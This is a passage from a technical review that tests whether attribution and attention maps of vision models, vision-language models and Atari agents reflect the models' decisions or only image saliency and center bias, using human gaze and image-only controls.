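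$$r_{HJ} = r_{HC}\,r_{JC} + r_{HJ\cdot C}\sqrt{(1 - r_{HC}^2)(1 - r_{JC}^2)}$$

The first term is the amount that resembling the center adds to or subtracts from the Judd map's score. Suppose, for illustration, that the remaining human maps have a correlation of −0.2 with the blob. The first term is then −0.2 × 0.877, or about −0.18. For the total score to be −0.063, the Judd map would need a partial correlation of about 0.24 with the human map. A map can therefore have a negative score and still contain useful information about the photo.

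A fairer correction keeps all the human maps and uses partial correlation to remove the effect of the center from each comparison. The published averages give the Judd maps a partial correlation of roughly 0.22 on the full set. The paper doesn't report the attention maps' correlations with the center blob, so we can't tell which maps would score higher. The two networks answered only about 60% of the questions correctly, so the study is a poor guide to current models, but later studies have the same problem with center bias.

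### Describing photos

In *Human Attention in Image Captioning* (He, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2019), five people described 1,000 photos aloud while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They looked at a greater variety of places than people in existing recordings who had viewed the same photos freely, and their gaze was less concentrated on the center.

The researchers tested a captioning network that computes a new set of weights over the image for each word. They averaged these weights over the whole caption and used the saliency model SalGAN as a control. The table gives normalized scanpath saliency (NSS), for which chance is 0.

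| Map | Gaze during free viewing | Gaze while describing |
|---|---|---|
| SalGAN | 1.93 | 1.62 |
| Captioning network's attention | 1.15 | 1.13 |

SalGAN matched people's gaze better than the captioning network's attention did, even when people were describing the photos. Center bias probably doesn't explain this, since SalGAN also scored higher on shuffled AUC, 0.677 to 0.622. SalGAN's lead was smaller when people were describing the photos than when they were viewing them freely. But the network's attention matched describers no better than it matched free viewers, although the network's task was also to describe the photos. Averaging the attention maps over each caption's words may have hidden some of the task's effect, because a caption that mentions a dog and then a ball produces a map that blends the two.

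How closely the network's attention matched human gaze was also unrelated to the quality of its captions, with a correlation of 0.01 across photos. An auditor who rejected the less human-looking maps would therefore not have removed the worse captions.

He and colleagues also examined the VGG-16 network that processed the photos. For 78% of the regions where describers looked, at least one of the 512 grids in its last convolutional layer had a strong peak there. With 512 grids, some of these matches must be luck, and the paper doesn't report how many to expect by chance. Still, the captioning network may have had information about regions that its attention map left dim.

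Conspicuous regions can also be useful for captioning. When the researchers built a captioning network that focused on regions chosen by a saliency model, a standard measure of caption quality rose from 0.81 to 0.89 on the COCO photo collection, and to 0.91 when they trained the saliency model on the gaze of people describing images. An attention map that resembles SalGAN's saliency map may therefore mark regions that help with the caption.

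### Recognizing objects and scenes

Attribution maps for classifiers can match people closely, but the best matches come from a method that partly copies the image. *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) measured in six ways which parts of 25 images mattered to people. In three of them, participants rated how recognizable small patches were, judged whether a dot had moved, and placed a dot from memory. The other three recorded eye fixations while people viewed the images freely, searched for an object, or searched for salient things. A statistical summary combined the six measures into one human map per image.

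The researchers blurred each attribution method's maps by the amount that made them best match the human maps. Methods based on guided backpropagation had an average correlation of 0.51 with the combined human map. Attention built into the networks averaged 0.38, and Grad-CAM and its relatives averaged 0.27. The best result, 0.71, came from AlexNet, one of the simplest networks in the study, with guided backpropagation averaged over noisy copies of the image.

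This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one from the 2018 randomization tests, in which guided backpropagation maps changed least when the learned weights were randomized. Attribution method explained 35.9% of the variation in how well maps matched people and architecture explained 25.3%, while the training images explained only 1.5%. We'd expect this if much of the match came from edges in the image, since blurring an object's edges produces a blob over it. Running the same comparison on untrained networks would show how much of the 0.71 depends on learning.

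Langlois and colleagues included GBVS and another saliency model in their appendix. They conclude that the attribution maps predicted the human measures "just as well" as models built for that purpose. This is a success for their aim, which was to predict people. For explaining the network, however, the saliency models serve as image-only controls, and the attribution maps only matched them.

Two experiments went beyond correlation by masking images. In one, 3,600 people saw grayscale images for 200 milliseconds and chose the best description. Only half of each image's area was visible, and an attribution map determined which half. People did better with the image's own map than with a map from a different image, and the gain was largest for guided backpropagation maps. In the other experiment, the researchers masked images with human maps and checked how far a network's original answer fell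 in its ranking of classes. It fell less with the image's own human map than with one from another image.

Both experiments show that the marked regions contain information that helps recognition. But a map from another image is a weak control, because almost any map that marks the main object would do better. A mask made from GBVS would probably help people too. The experiments also don't compare how a network's answers change when its images are masked with its own attribution maps and with a saliency model's maps, which is the comparison that matters most for faithfulness.

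*Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues, 2021) divided each image into 16 blocks and compared the first fixations of 45 people with the peaks of Grad-CAM maps for three networks. The peak fell in the same block as the human fixation in 17.1% of images for vNet, a network designed to resemble the visual system, and in 11.7% for a standard network trained on the same images. Chance was 6.25%. A center blob would have been a useful control.

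The researchers take this as evidence that vNet has more human-like priorities. But vNet's peaks fell mostly in the center blocks, as did nearly all of the average human fixations. If these are the four middle blocks, at least one of them must contain about a quarter of the human fixations. Always choosing that block, without looking at the images, would score about 25% or more and beat vNet.

The third network in the study recognized 95.5% of the objects, compared with 90.0% for people, but its peaks agreed least with their fixations. So classifiers, like captioning networks, can be more accurate without agreeing more with human gaze. *Guiding Visual Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that trying to steer classifiers toward the regions people look at did not increase the overall match between Grad-CAM maps and gaze. Either the networks still used other regions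 or Grad-CAM failed to show the change, and comparing the maps with gaze cannot show which.

### Four captioning models and eight controls

Christian and colleagues made the most thorough comparison with saliency models. They trained four captioning models on the same data, each with an encoder that processes the image and a decoder that writes the words. The encoder was either a convolutional network (CNN) or a vision transformer (ViT), and the decoder was either a transformer or an LSTM, an older design that carries a running memory from word to word.

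Of the 49 viewers, 22 described the content of 200 photos, each containing at least one person. The other 27 chose a person in each photo and said what that person was paying attention to. The researchers scored each map by its rank correlation with each viewer's fixation map, as a percentage of the average correlation between two viewers. They call that average the human upper bound, but a map can score above 100% because a single viewer's gaze is a noisy prediction of another's.

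The controls included three saliency models, edges, brightness, and three maps of what usually attracts people's gaze (a center prior, a person map, and a face map). The center prior was the average fixation map from the other 199 photos. The person and face maps came from human annotations. The table also includes two larger models, Molmo and Qwen3.5, and shows each score after the researchers used a partial correlation to control for the center prior.

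| Map | Describing | Center removed | Another person's attention | Center removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN with LSTM | 89% | 54% | 89% | 68% |
| ViT with LSTM | 83% | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| CNN with transformer | 61% | 48% | 74% | 54% |
| ViT with transformer | 48% | 36% | 57% | 52% |
| Itti-Koch | 42% | 41% | 37% | 35% |
| GBVS | 92% | 21% | 76% | 20% |
| Spectral residual | 77% | 72% | 68% | 60% |
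| Edges (Sobel) | 80% | 66% | 67% | 53% |
| Brightness | −12% | −9% | −15% | −13% |
| Center prior | 94% | −3% | 74% | −2% |
| People | 80% | 72% | 98% | 92% |
| Faces | 79% | 54% | 87% | 67% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 94% | 89% | 86% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66% | 32% | 76% | 54% |

In each task, a simple map beat all four trained models. The center prior reached 94% when people described the photos, and the map of people reached 98% when they reported someone's attention. Without these controls, an attention map's score of 89% would look like strong evidence of human-like vision.

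GBVS seemed the best saliency model, but its maps correlated at 0.93 with the center prior, and most of its score disappeared once the center was removed. Gaze-trained saliency models may have a similar weakness. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) tested which simple predictors best explained the maps of six saliency models. The main predictor was distance from the center for the four models trained on human attention, and local differences in brightness for the two classical models.

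The best trained model, the CNN with an LSTM, beat all three saliency models on the task about another person's attention and all but GBVS on the description task. Christian and colleagues conclude that it captures information that purely stimulus-driven models miss. With the center removed, however, spectral residual (72%) and plain edges (66%) scored higher than all four trained models on the description task, which weakens the conclusion for that task. The CNN with an LSTM still scored higher than both on the other task.

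The blur may account for part of this reversal. The table reports the saliency models and edges at their best-scoring blur, but the trained models' maps without blur. Blurring would have raised the trained models' original scores too, so the 18-point gap between spectral residual and the CNN with an LSTM is probably too large, though the appendix doesn't report the trained models' partial correlations after blurring.

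Molmo kept the most agreement with human gaze of any model after the center was removed. Its maps were also the most similar to edges, with a correlation of 0.46, and correlated at 0.56 with spectral residual. Removing spectral residual as well as the center would show whether Molmo's lead comes from following fine detail in the photo or from finding the right objects.

Some evidence suggests that the trained models' maps contain more than edges. Christian and colleagues used the maps to predict brain activity in eight people who had viewed about 1,000 other photos. Edge maps predicted activity in early visual cortex better than the trained models' maps did, and spectral residual maps predicted it better still. In later visual areas, which respond to objects, faces and bodies, the trained models' maps did better than edge maps. This comparison tests the maps against people's brain responses,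 so it does not measure what the captions depended on.

The way the researchers selected the maps also limits what the maps can show about the models. A transformer decoder has many attention heads, each with its own weights over the image. The researchers chose the head that best matched human gaze, from 32 heads for the two models they trained and from 784 for Molmo. They tested the choice on separate photos, so it is a fair way to measure how human-like a head can be. But the head that best matches human gaze may not be the one that most affects the caption.

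Each LSTM model had only one map. The weights in that map were nearly equal, and the slight differences between them may have had little influence on the words.

### Agreement with people as evidence of plausibility

A high match with gaze shows that a map marks places where people look, but not that changing those places would change the model's output. Computing the match doesn't involve altering the image or running the model again. The center prior, for example, matched people at 94% even though it doesn't use a model.

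People also look at places for reasons that don't apply to a model. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, point out that the eye sees sharply only in a small area, so people have to search. They sometimes look where an object seemed likely to be but wasn't. They also sometimes recognize a scene at a glance, without looking directly at the part they recognized it by. A convolutional network processes the whole image, including the areas its attribution map leaves unmarked. According to the attribution method, those areas didn't contribute to the decision.

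The human reference map depends on how researchers collect it. Müller and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with three kinds of human map: natural gaze during categorization, deliberate pointing with the eyes, and areas selected by hand. For photos of single objects, Grad-CAM agreed best with the areas selected by hand. For indoor scenes it agreed least with natural gaze, and for landscapes it agreed poorly with all three. Grad-CAM's map of each image was the same in all three comparisons, so its faithfulness can't have changed with the choice of human map.

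Some studies nevertheless treat gaze as ground truth for attribution maps. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) does so for classifiers of birds, chest X-rays and facial expressions. Its results also show that agreement between the maps and gaze depends on the measure. For a network based on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, the maps overlapped almost completely with gaze by one measure, but their linear correlation with it was close to zero. An expert's gaze on an X-ray may well indicate where the disease is, but a faithful map should differ from it if the classifier has learned to recognize the hospital from a mark in the corner.

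Making maps more human-like can make them less faithful. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* tuned a method's settings to make its maps resemble human attention as closely as possible. For image classifiers, the maps became more plausible but did worse on deletion and insertion tests. For object detectors, both plausibility and test results improved. Human attention can therefore be a useful guide when a model uses the same regions as people, but checking whether it does requires a separate test.

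A map can also resemble human gaze without explaining any decision about a task. Dallain and colleagues note that DINO's attention resembles human gaze. DINO had no task such as answering a question or naming an object, so the resemblance must come from the structure of images and from how DINO learned to represent them.

### Changing the task on the same photo

Changing the instruction while keeping the photo can test whether an attribution map reflects more than what stands out in the image. Agreement on a single task can't test this, because an image-only control produces the same map whatever the instruction is.

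Suppose researchers have gaze recordings and model maps for two tasks, search and free viewing. Let $r_{SF}$ be the correlation between the model's search map and people's free-viewing gaze, and name the other three correlations in the same way. The advantage of matching the tasks is

$$\Delta = (r_{SS} - r_{SF}) + (r_{FF} - r_{FS})$$

Any image-only control produces the same map for search and free viewing, so $r_{SS} = r_{FS}$ and $r_{FF} = r_{SF}$. The terms cancel and $\Delta$ is zero, however well the control matches gaze. Center bias and blur can raise all four correlations, but they cannot produce a positive $\Delta$ on their own.

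Christian and colleagues measured how much each map changed between their two tasks, which is a simpler test. The correlation between a model's two maps of the same photo was 0.745 and 0.767 for the LSTM models, which matched gaze best, and 0.344 and 0.349 for the transformer models, which matched it worst. It was 0.658 for people's average gaze and would be 1 for a fixed saliency map. The LSTM models' maps changed less between tasks than people's gaze did, and the transformer models' maps changed more.

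A large change in a map is not necessarily a good one, because the map could move to the wrong place or change at random. Christian and colleagues compared each map with gaze from the same task, but did not report whether the map matched that gaze better than it matched gaze from the other task. The extra training before the second task may also explain part of the change.

Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, ran the full comparison without changing the models' weights. The study used 4,887 photos with gaze recordings from two groups of ten people. One group searched for a given object, such as a clock or a bottle, and the other studied the photos for a memory test. Zhang gave two models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, similar instructions and asked them to list the places they would look at. Each model answered 20 times per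 photo and task, and Zhang combined the top five points from each answer into a smoothed map.

The table gives the four correlations, and $\Delta$ calculated from these rounded values.

| Model and photos | $r_{SS}$ | $r_{SF}$ | $r_{FF}$ | $r_{FS}$ | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, object present | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Gemma, object present | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
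| Qwen, object absent | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Gemma, object absent | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Any image-only control | | | | | 0 |

Both models matched search gaze better when they had the search instruction, and free-viewing gaze better when they had the memory instruction. When the object was present, the better match with search gaze could just mean that the models found the object, since the instruction asked them to point at it. Photos without the object are a harder test because the models had to name places where a bottle might be, such as near a table. Those places still matched where people had searched.

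Whether Qwen and Gemma clearly beat the saliency model DeepGaze II depends on the task. In an earlier study on the same data, DeepGaze II correlated with human gaze at 0.46 for free viewing, about the same as Qwen's 0.48 and slightly above Gemma's 0.42 to 0.43. For search, it reached only 0.24 when the object was present and 0.30 when it was absent, well below both models. The comparison is approximate because the two studies may have prepared their maps differently.

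The models matched only some features of human search. People looked near the center in both tasks, while the models' points clustered there only under the memory instruction. During search, the order of the points hardly matched the order of human fixations. Qwen often answered that the object was absent and only then listed places where it might have been, whereas a person checks one place after another. Its map can therefore match where people searched even though the model reached its answer differently.

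### Points a model names and attention inside it

The points in Zhang's main experiment answer a question about where to look, so they are not an attribution map for another decision. A model could name the table in a photo as a likely place for a bottle because it learned from text and other photos that bottles stand on tables. But its conclusion that the photo contains no bottle might depend on different parts of the image.

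The wording of a prompt can shape which points a model picks out in an image. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) asked GPT-4o to act as an expert on visual saliency and predict where people would look. The prompt requested 20 to 25 points on things such as hazards, faces, vehicles and text, with a mild center bias. If the resulting map favors faces and the center, it may only show that the model followed the prompt.

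Zhang also read attention weights from the two models' layers. For the search task, the map showed where attention from the object's word exceeded attention from the rest of the prompt. The map for the memory task used the word "remember" in the same way. These maps generally matched gaze less well than the points the models named, but they still matched it better when the model and the viewers had the same task.

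| Attention inside the model | $r_{SS}$ | $r_{SF}$ | $r_{FF}$ | $r_{FS}$ | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, object present | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Gemma, object present | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, object absent | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Gemma, object absent | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.26 |

This result is closer to an attribution map, but the method favored it. Zhang used 54 pilot photos to choose the layers whose attention best matched human gaze, and chose different layers for the two tasks. For Qwen, the search map came from layers 26 to 44 and the memory map from layer 24. Part of the difference between the maps could come from reading different layers and words. Using the same layers and the same word for both prompts would isolate the effect of the instruction.

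Qwen also generates reasoning text before it answers, and Zhang found that this text changed with the task in the same direction. It was closer in meaning to the object during search, and to words such as "striking" and "noticeable" during the memory task. For one buffet scene, the text discussed where a bottle might stand under the search instruction and described a pineapple pie as eye-catching under the memory instruction. Zhang cautions that this text may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

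A positive $\Delta$ rules out that a map only copies the image, but the map can respond to the instruction and still miss what the answer depends on. For example, the word "bottle" may direct attention to bottle-shaped objects, but in layers that have little effect on the final answer. An experimenter could test this in the buffet scene by adding a bottle where the search map is high, then where it is low, and checking how often Qwen reports it. Removing the plates and table but keeping the pie would show whether the places Qwen names depend on the objects its reasoning mentions.

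## Game-playing agents compared with motion and saliency controls

Video games are useful for testing whether an agent's attribution maps highlight what stands out on the screen or what the agent has learned about reward. The two can differ, since a bright, flashing object may be worthless while a few dull pixels determine whether the player survives. Experimenters can also rearrange the scene and watch what the agent does next.

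### Why one frame gives several maps

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward, such as points. Most of these studies use Atari games, in which a neural network receives the screen and computes a score for each joystick action. The network often receives the last four frames together so that it can detect motion. The rule that turns frames into actions is the agent's policy. Many agents also estimate how much reward is still to come, which is called the value. A policy map shows which parts of the frame affect the choice of action, and a value map shows which parts affect the value estimate.

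Some agents combine the two. A deep Q-network (DQN) computes one number for each action $a$ in situation $s$:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)$$

Here $V$ is the value of the situation, and $A$, called the advantage, is what the choice of action adds or subtracts. In the submarine game Seaquest, if a low oxygen bar takes 10 points off $Q$ for every action, a map of $Q$ for "fire" will mark the bar, even though low oxygen doesn't make firing better or worse than any other action.

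### Blur maps of Atari agents

Greydanus and colleagues used policy and value maps to explain how strong agents played. They made the maps by blurring one small area of the image at a time, a method that gives higher scores where local contrast is higher. In Space Invaders, the maps seemed to show an agent picking out individual aliens and aiming at them. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the value map highlighted one end of the wall when the agent began to dig a tunnel through it.

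While the ball was approaching, the Pong agent's map marked little besides the agent's own paddle, and it barely marked the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and had overfit to its opponent. But the agent's network had a memory, and the method blurred only the current frame, so the agent could still have worked out the ball's position from earlier frames. It may therefore have been tracking the ball closely even though the map barely marked it.

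In another experiment, where the answer was partly known, they added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen and trained agents to imitate an expert agent. The pixels encoded the expert's action for one group and were random for the other. Both groups matched or beat human baselines and looked alike in play. In all three games tested, the maps clearly differed between agents with useful hints and agents with random ones. A control map based only on the image would have shown the hint pixels much the same way in both groups. The result is therefore good evidence that blur maps can reflect what an agent has learned, though the paper gives example frames and no scores.

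The maps also changed people's judgments. Of 31 students who watched videos of two Breakout agents, 48.4% thought the agent that used the hints had the more robust strategy, and 35.5% chose the other. After they saw the maps, 25.8% chose the agent that used the hints, and 58.1% chose the other.

### Testing the explanations by changing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents that 11 papers had based on attribution maps. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behavior, but only three were tested with a further experiment. None of the eight claims from Greydanus and colleagues was tested this way.

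Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations with Toybox, a version of Atari games that lets experimenters edit the game state. The edited frames are drawn by the game itself, unlike a frame with a blurred spot.

If an agent playing Breakout has learned to aim at tunnels through the bricks, its attribution map should highlight a tunnel wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the wall of bricks sideways, and also by mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle. The highlighting on the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left, strengthened when it moved right, and disappeared after mirroring. Either the agent had not learned a general rule about tunnels, or the map did not show it.

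The same result is evidence that blur maps do more than copy the screen. Mirroring the scene also mirrors its contrast, so a map driven by contrast alone would have flipped too. The difference must come from the network, which may have learned to tunnel on only one side.

In the maze game Amidar, the maps marked the score display almost as strongly as the player's character. The agent may have been using the score to guide its route. To test this, Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score, randomized it, froze it or made it count down. The agent earned less reward, often because it died early, but the maps kept marking the display about as strongly as before.

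They conclude that the maps do not determine the agent's behavior. But changing the display did harm the agent's play, which confirmed that the agent depended on this conspicuous part of the screen, as the maps suggested. The maps did not show which changes to the display would matter.

The correlations between the change in reward and the change in the mark on the display were weak, from 0.04 to 0.27 for maps that mask whole objects. The paper's text describes all but one as insignificant, but its results table gives $p$-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Neither set of significance results means much, because consecutive moments in a game are not independent and the mark was set to zero once an agent died.

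In Amidar, enemies close to the player seemed to get stronger marks, as one would expect if the agent had learned to avoid them. The blur maps weakly supported this during ordinary play, with correlations between an enemy's distance from the player and the strength of its mark ranging from −0.19 to −0.32 across the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. Something else that varied with distance during play, such as the enemy's place on the board, probably caused the original pattern.

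### Human gaze, motion and saliency as references

Guo and colleagues compared agents' maps with human attention and with two image-only controls. The human data came from *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), a set of recordings of four people playing 20 games for a total of 117 hours. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, or ran at a third of normal speed while the player held a key down. At normal speed, a player responds about a quarter of a second after the frame that prompted the response, and often has no time to look at a second threat. With the pauses, players averaged 440 points in Breakout, compared with about 30 in two earlier studies.

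Guo and colleagues could not use these recordings directly, because agents make mistakes that lead to situations skilled people rarely encounter. Instead, they trained a network on the recordings to predict where a person would look in any frame. On held-out recordings, its predictions had an AUC of 0.968 and a correlation of 0.562 with human gaze.

The researchers trained 540 agents on six games with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The agents differed only in their random seed and discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones. For each game, the researchers took 100 frames from a trained agent's play and made blur maps of those frames at successive stages of training. The maps from five agents were very similar, with a mean correlation of 0.924, and the researchers averaged them.

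One control was optical flow, which measures how far each part of the picture moved since the previous frame. The other was the Itti-Koch saliency model.

The untrained networks' maps had a correlation of 0.170 with predicted human attention, and training raised it to 0.320. Trained agents' maps matched human attention better than they matched either control. Guo and colleagues also correlated each kind of similarity with the agents' game scores over ten stages of training. In the table, a positive number means the maps became more like the reference as the score rose. The first figure in each cell uses Pearson correlation as the measure of similarity, and the second uses KL divergence with its sign reversed.

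| Game | Human attention | Motion | Itti-Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.66, 0.62 | 0.64, 0.55 | −0.66, −0.22 |
| Freeway | 0.88, 0.89 | 0.77, −0.08 | −0.08, −0.88 |
| Frostbite | 0.79, 0.62 | −0.09, −0.44 | 0.69, −0.90 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.91, 0.89 | 0.82, 0.81 | −0.59, −0.81 |
| Seaquest | 0.82, 0.93 | −0.12, 0.42 | −0.65, −0.64 |
| Average | 0.813, 0.790 | 0.404, 0.251 | −0.258, −0.688 |

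The appendix lists the second motion figure for Freeway as 0.080, but the published average is correct only if that figure is negative. The sixth game, Montezuma's Revenge, is missing because the agents never scored a point in it.

Guo and colleagues conclude that image features drive the maps early in training and that reward then reshapes them. The averages fit this account, but the games differ a good deal. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, similarity to motion tracked the score nearly as well as similarity to human attention did, so an agent that learned to follow whatever moves would produce much the same result. In Seaquest and Frostbite, motion is a poor substitute for human attention, so these games provide better evidence that the agents learned something more specific than following motion.

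Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes, is the odd case in the saliency results. As the score rose, the maps became more like the Itti-Koch map by one measure and less like it by the other. The measures could disagree because training concentrated the agents' maps on a few objects. KL divergence mainly penalizes a map for missing places the saliency model marks, and the saliency model marks many. A concentrated map therefore gets a worse KL score even when the objects it highlights are conspicuous. The average of −0.688 may partly measure how concentrated the maps became.

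Each correlation is also calculated from only ten stages of training. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate, even if they are unrelated. Two of the ten correlations for human attention, the KL figures for Breakout and Frostbite, narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance. When Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with frames and fixations from human play, four of the five games gave similar results. In the fifth, Frostbite, the two measures had correlations of −0.46 and 0.34 with the score, neither of them significant.

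Guo and colleagues report how closely the agents' maps matched the controls, but not how closely the controls matched the human attention model on the same frames. Without that figure, it is hard to say whether 0.320 is high. In the studies of photographs, saliency models often matched people better than the networks' own maps did.

To diagnose the agents' mistakes, the researchers also compared the maps with human attention in frames from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less like human attention in these frames than in ordinary ones, which the researchers took as a sign of poor perception. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more like human attention, which suggested that the agents detected the danger but chose badly. However, an enemy is usually right next to the player just before a loss, so a map that marks moving objects might also match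 human attention better in these frames. Applying the motion control to the same frames would show how much of the increased similarity motion explains.

Guo and colleagues also examined agents trained with six other algorithms, but compared these only with human attention. The correlation between game score and similarity to human attention averaged 0.631 over five games, ranging from 0.298 in Frostbite to 0.927 in Ms. Pac-Man. They cropped out the displayed game score before comparing the maps, because agents trained with some of the algorithms have maps that highlight it. Cropping made the algorithms comparable but removed a conspicuous area where agents and people differ.

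### Blur maps compared with random maps

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested five perturbation methods on DQN agents in four games, using 1,000 frames per game. Four were Greydanus's blur, black patches, RISE and LIME, which hides groups of similar pixels. The fifth, SARFA, gives a high score only where a change affects the chosen action in particular.

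When Huber and colleagues randomized the agents' weights, starting with the output layer, most maps changed. The blur maps changed much less than the others when only the output layer was random, although that layer affects the action most directly. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. The cause was the formula, which adds up the changes in all the actions' scores. When the researchers counted only the change in the chosen action's score, the maps depended far more on the output layer.

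They also ran insertion tests with either black or random noise as the fill-in, and measured the effect on $Q$, to capture the value of the situation, and on the advantage, to capture the choice of action. These are the average scores for Frostbite, where higher is better:

| Map | Value, black | Action, black | Value, noise | Action, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patches | 5.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
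| SARFA | 1.53 | 1.22 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| RISE | 2.40 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Blur | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Random map | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.40 |

The blur maps did about as well as random ones. Across all four games, they beat random maps in all eight comparisons with black fill-in, but in only three of the eight with noise. Scores also varied so much between frames that many of these differences are smaller than one standard deviation.

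As with photographs, each method did best when the test altered the frame the same way the method did. The method that used black patches did best on the value test when the fill-in was black. After the researchers switched it to gray patches, it did best with noise fill-in in three games and fell to about the level of random maps with black fill-in. SARFA was best at identifying what mattered for the action, and none of the SARFA maps the researchers inspected marked the displayed game score. The other methods' maps regularly marked it, which makes sense because the score helps in estimating the value of a situation but is of little use in choosing the next move.

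Random maps are a weak control here. Atari backgrounds are mostly black, so in the test with black fill-in, a map that marked every bright pixel would restore all the objects early. Even the unprocessed frame might therefore score well if used as a map.

### Attribution during training

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) followed agents' attribution maps through training, then changed the game to test what the maps suggested. They labeled the objects in 50 inputs per game and tracked each object's share of the total attribution. They mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation, and repeated the main Atari and Pong analyses with gradients, SmoothGrad and blur maps.

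In Breakout, the shares of the bricks and the displayed score initially fell for agents trained with each of four algorithms, while those of the ball and paddle rose, before the agents' play noticeably improved. Later, the bricks' share rose to about 60% for DQN and its variant QR-DQN, but stayed near 20% for PPO and A2C, which learn a policy directly.

Beylier and colleagues then changed the color of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while PPO and A2C agents played about as well as before. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above it had no measurable effect on any agent. The maps had therefore correctly shown which agents depended on how the bricks looked, even though the bricks stood out equally for all of them.

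DQN's memory seems to be part of the cause. DQN stores past moments of play and learns from them repeatedly. When this memory was small, the bricks' share stayed at about 25%, and the agents coped better with recolored bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

A second experiment used two versions of Pong with two balls. In one, only the first ball affected the reward. In the other, the agent also gained a point for hitting the second ball and lost one for missing it. Attribution shifted to the second ball when it affected the reward, and when agents could reach only one ball, they usually went for the one with more attribution. Swapping the balls' colors did not change the pattern. However, the second ball also moved differently in the two versions, passing through the opponent's paddle in one and bouncing off it in the other, which could explain some of the shift.

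The size of an object's share of the attribution is harder to interpret than a change in that share. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball, its share rose even in untrained networks. Larger objects contain more pixels, and the method adds up the attribution on all of them.

### Whether the shift comes from the agent or the blur

The change that Guo and colleagues found during training must come from the agents. The researchers used the same frames at every stage, so contrast, motion and the effect of the blur on each frame stayed the same, and only the networks' weights changed. The discount factor also affected the maps. In one Breakout frame, the map centered on the ball when the factor was 0.9 and on the number of remaining lives when it was 0.9999, a difference that no property of the frame or the blur can explain.

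The starting point is another matter. An untrained network's map could follow contrast because the network is more sensitive to conspicuous objects, or because blurring changes those objects more. For small changes, the blur score at a given place is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}g^2c^2$, where $g$ is the network's sensitivity there and $c$ is how much the blur changes the picture. Suppose a frame contains a dull enemy and some bright scenery, and training triples the network's sensitivity to the enemy:

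| | Dull enemy | Bright scenery |
|---|---|---|
| Change made by the blur, $c$ | 1 | 3 |
| Sensitivity before training | 1 | 1 |
| Score before training | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Sensitivity after training | 3 | 1 |
| Score after training | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Score after ÷ score before | 9 | 1 |

The first map looks driven by the image, although the network is equally sensitive to both objects. In the second, the two objects have equal scores even though the trained network is three times as sensitive to the enemy. Dividing the second map by the first cancels the contrast and shows where sensitivity grew. Experimenters could do this with the maps they already have, except in areas with little contrast, where both scores are close to zero.

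An agent can become more sensitive to an object without its choices depending on it more. Guo and colleagues used the same all-action formula that Huber and colleagues found to be only weakly tied to the output layer. That formula also registers changes that raise every action's score equally. Repeating the analysis with the chosen action's probability would show whether the shift during training involves the agent's decisions. The experiment with recolored bricks gives more direct evidence that agents come to depend on particular objects, but it covers only one game. Nobody has yet run a similar experiment on Frostbite, where the two saliency measures disagree.

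## Web and robot agents tested by changing what they see

A web agent receives a screenshot and an instruction, writes some reasoning, and outputs an action such as a click at given coordinates. It then receives a new screenshot and continues. Robots can work in a similar loop. Many are now controlled by vision-language-action models, which take camera images, a written instruction and often the robot's joint positions, and output a short sequence of movements.

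With these agents, experimenters have to ask whether the map highlights what stands out and whether the agent acts on what stands out. They can test the second without a map, by changing the web page or the simulated kitchen and watching what the agent does.

Comparing the maps with saliency is a separate task. None of the studies discussed below ran a saliency model from vision science on its agents' images, and no published study of a web or robot agent appears to have done so.

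### Changing how an item looks on a web page

In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) restyled the first item in each list on saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR, without changing the item's text or function. The 48 variants changed its background color, text color, typeface, text size, overall size, sharpness, place on the page or order in the list.

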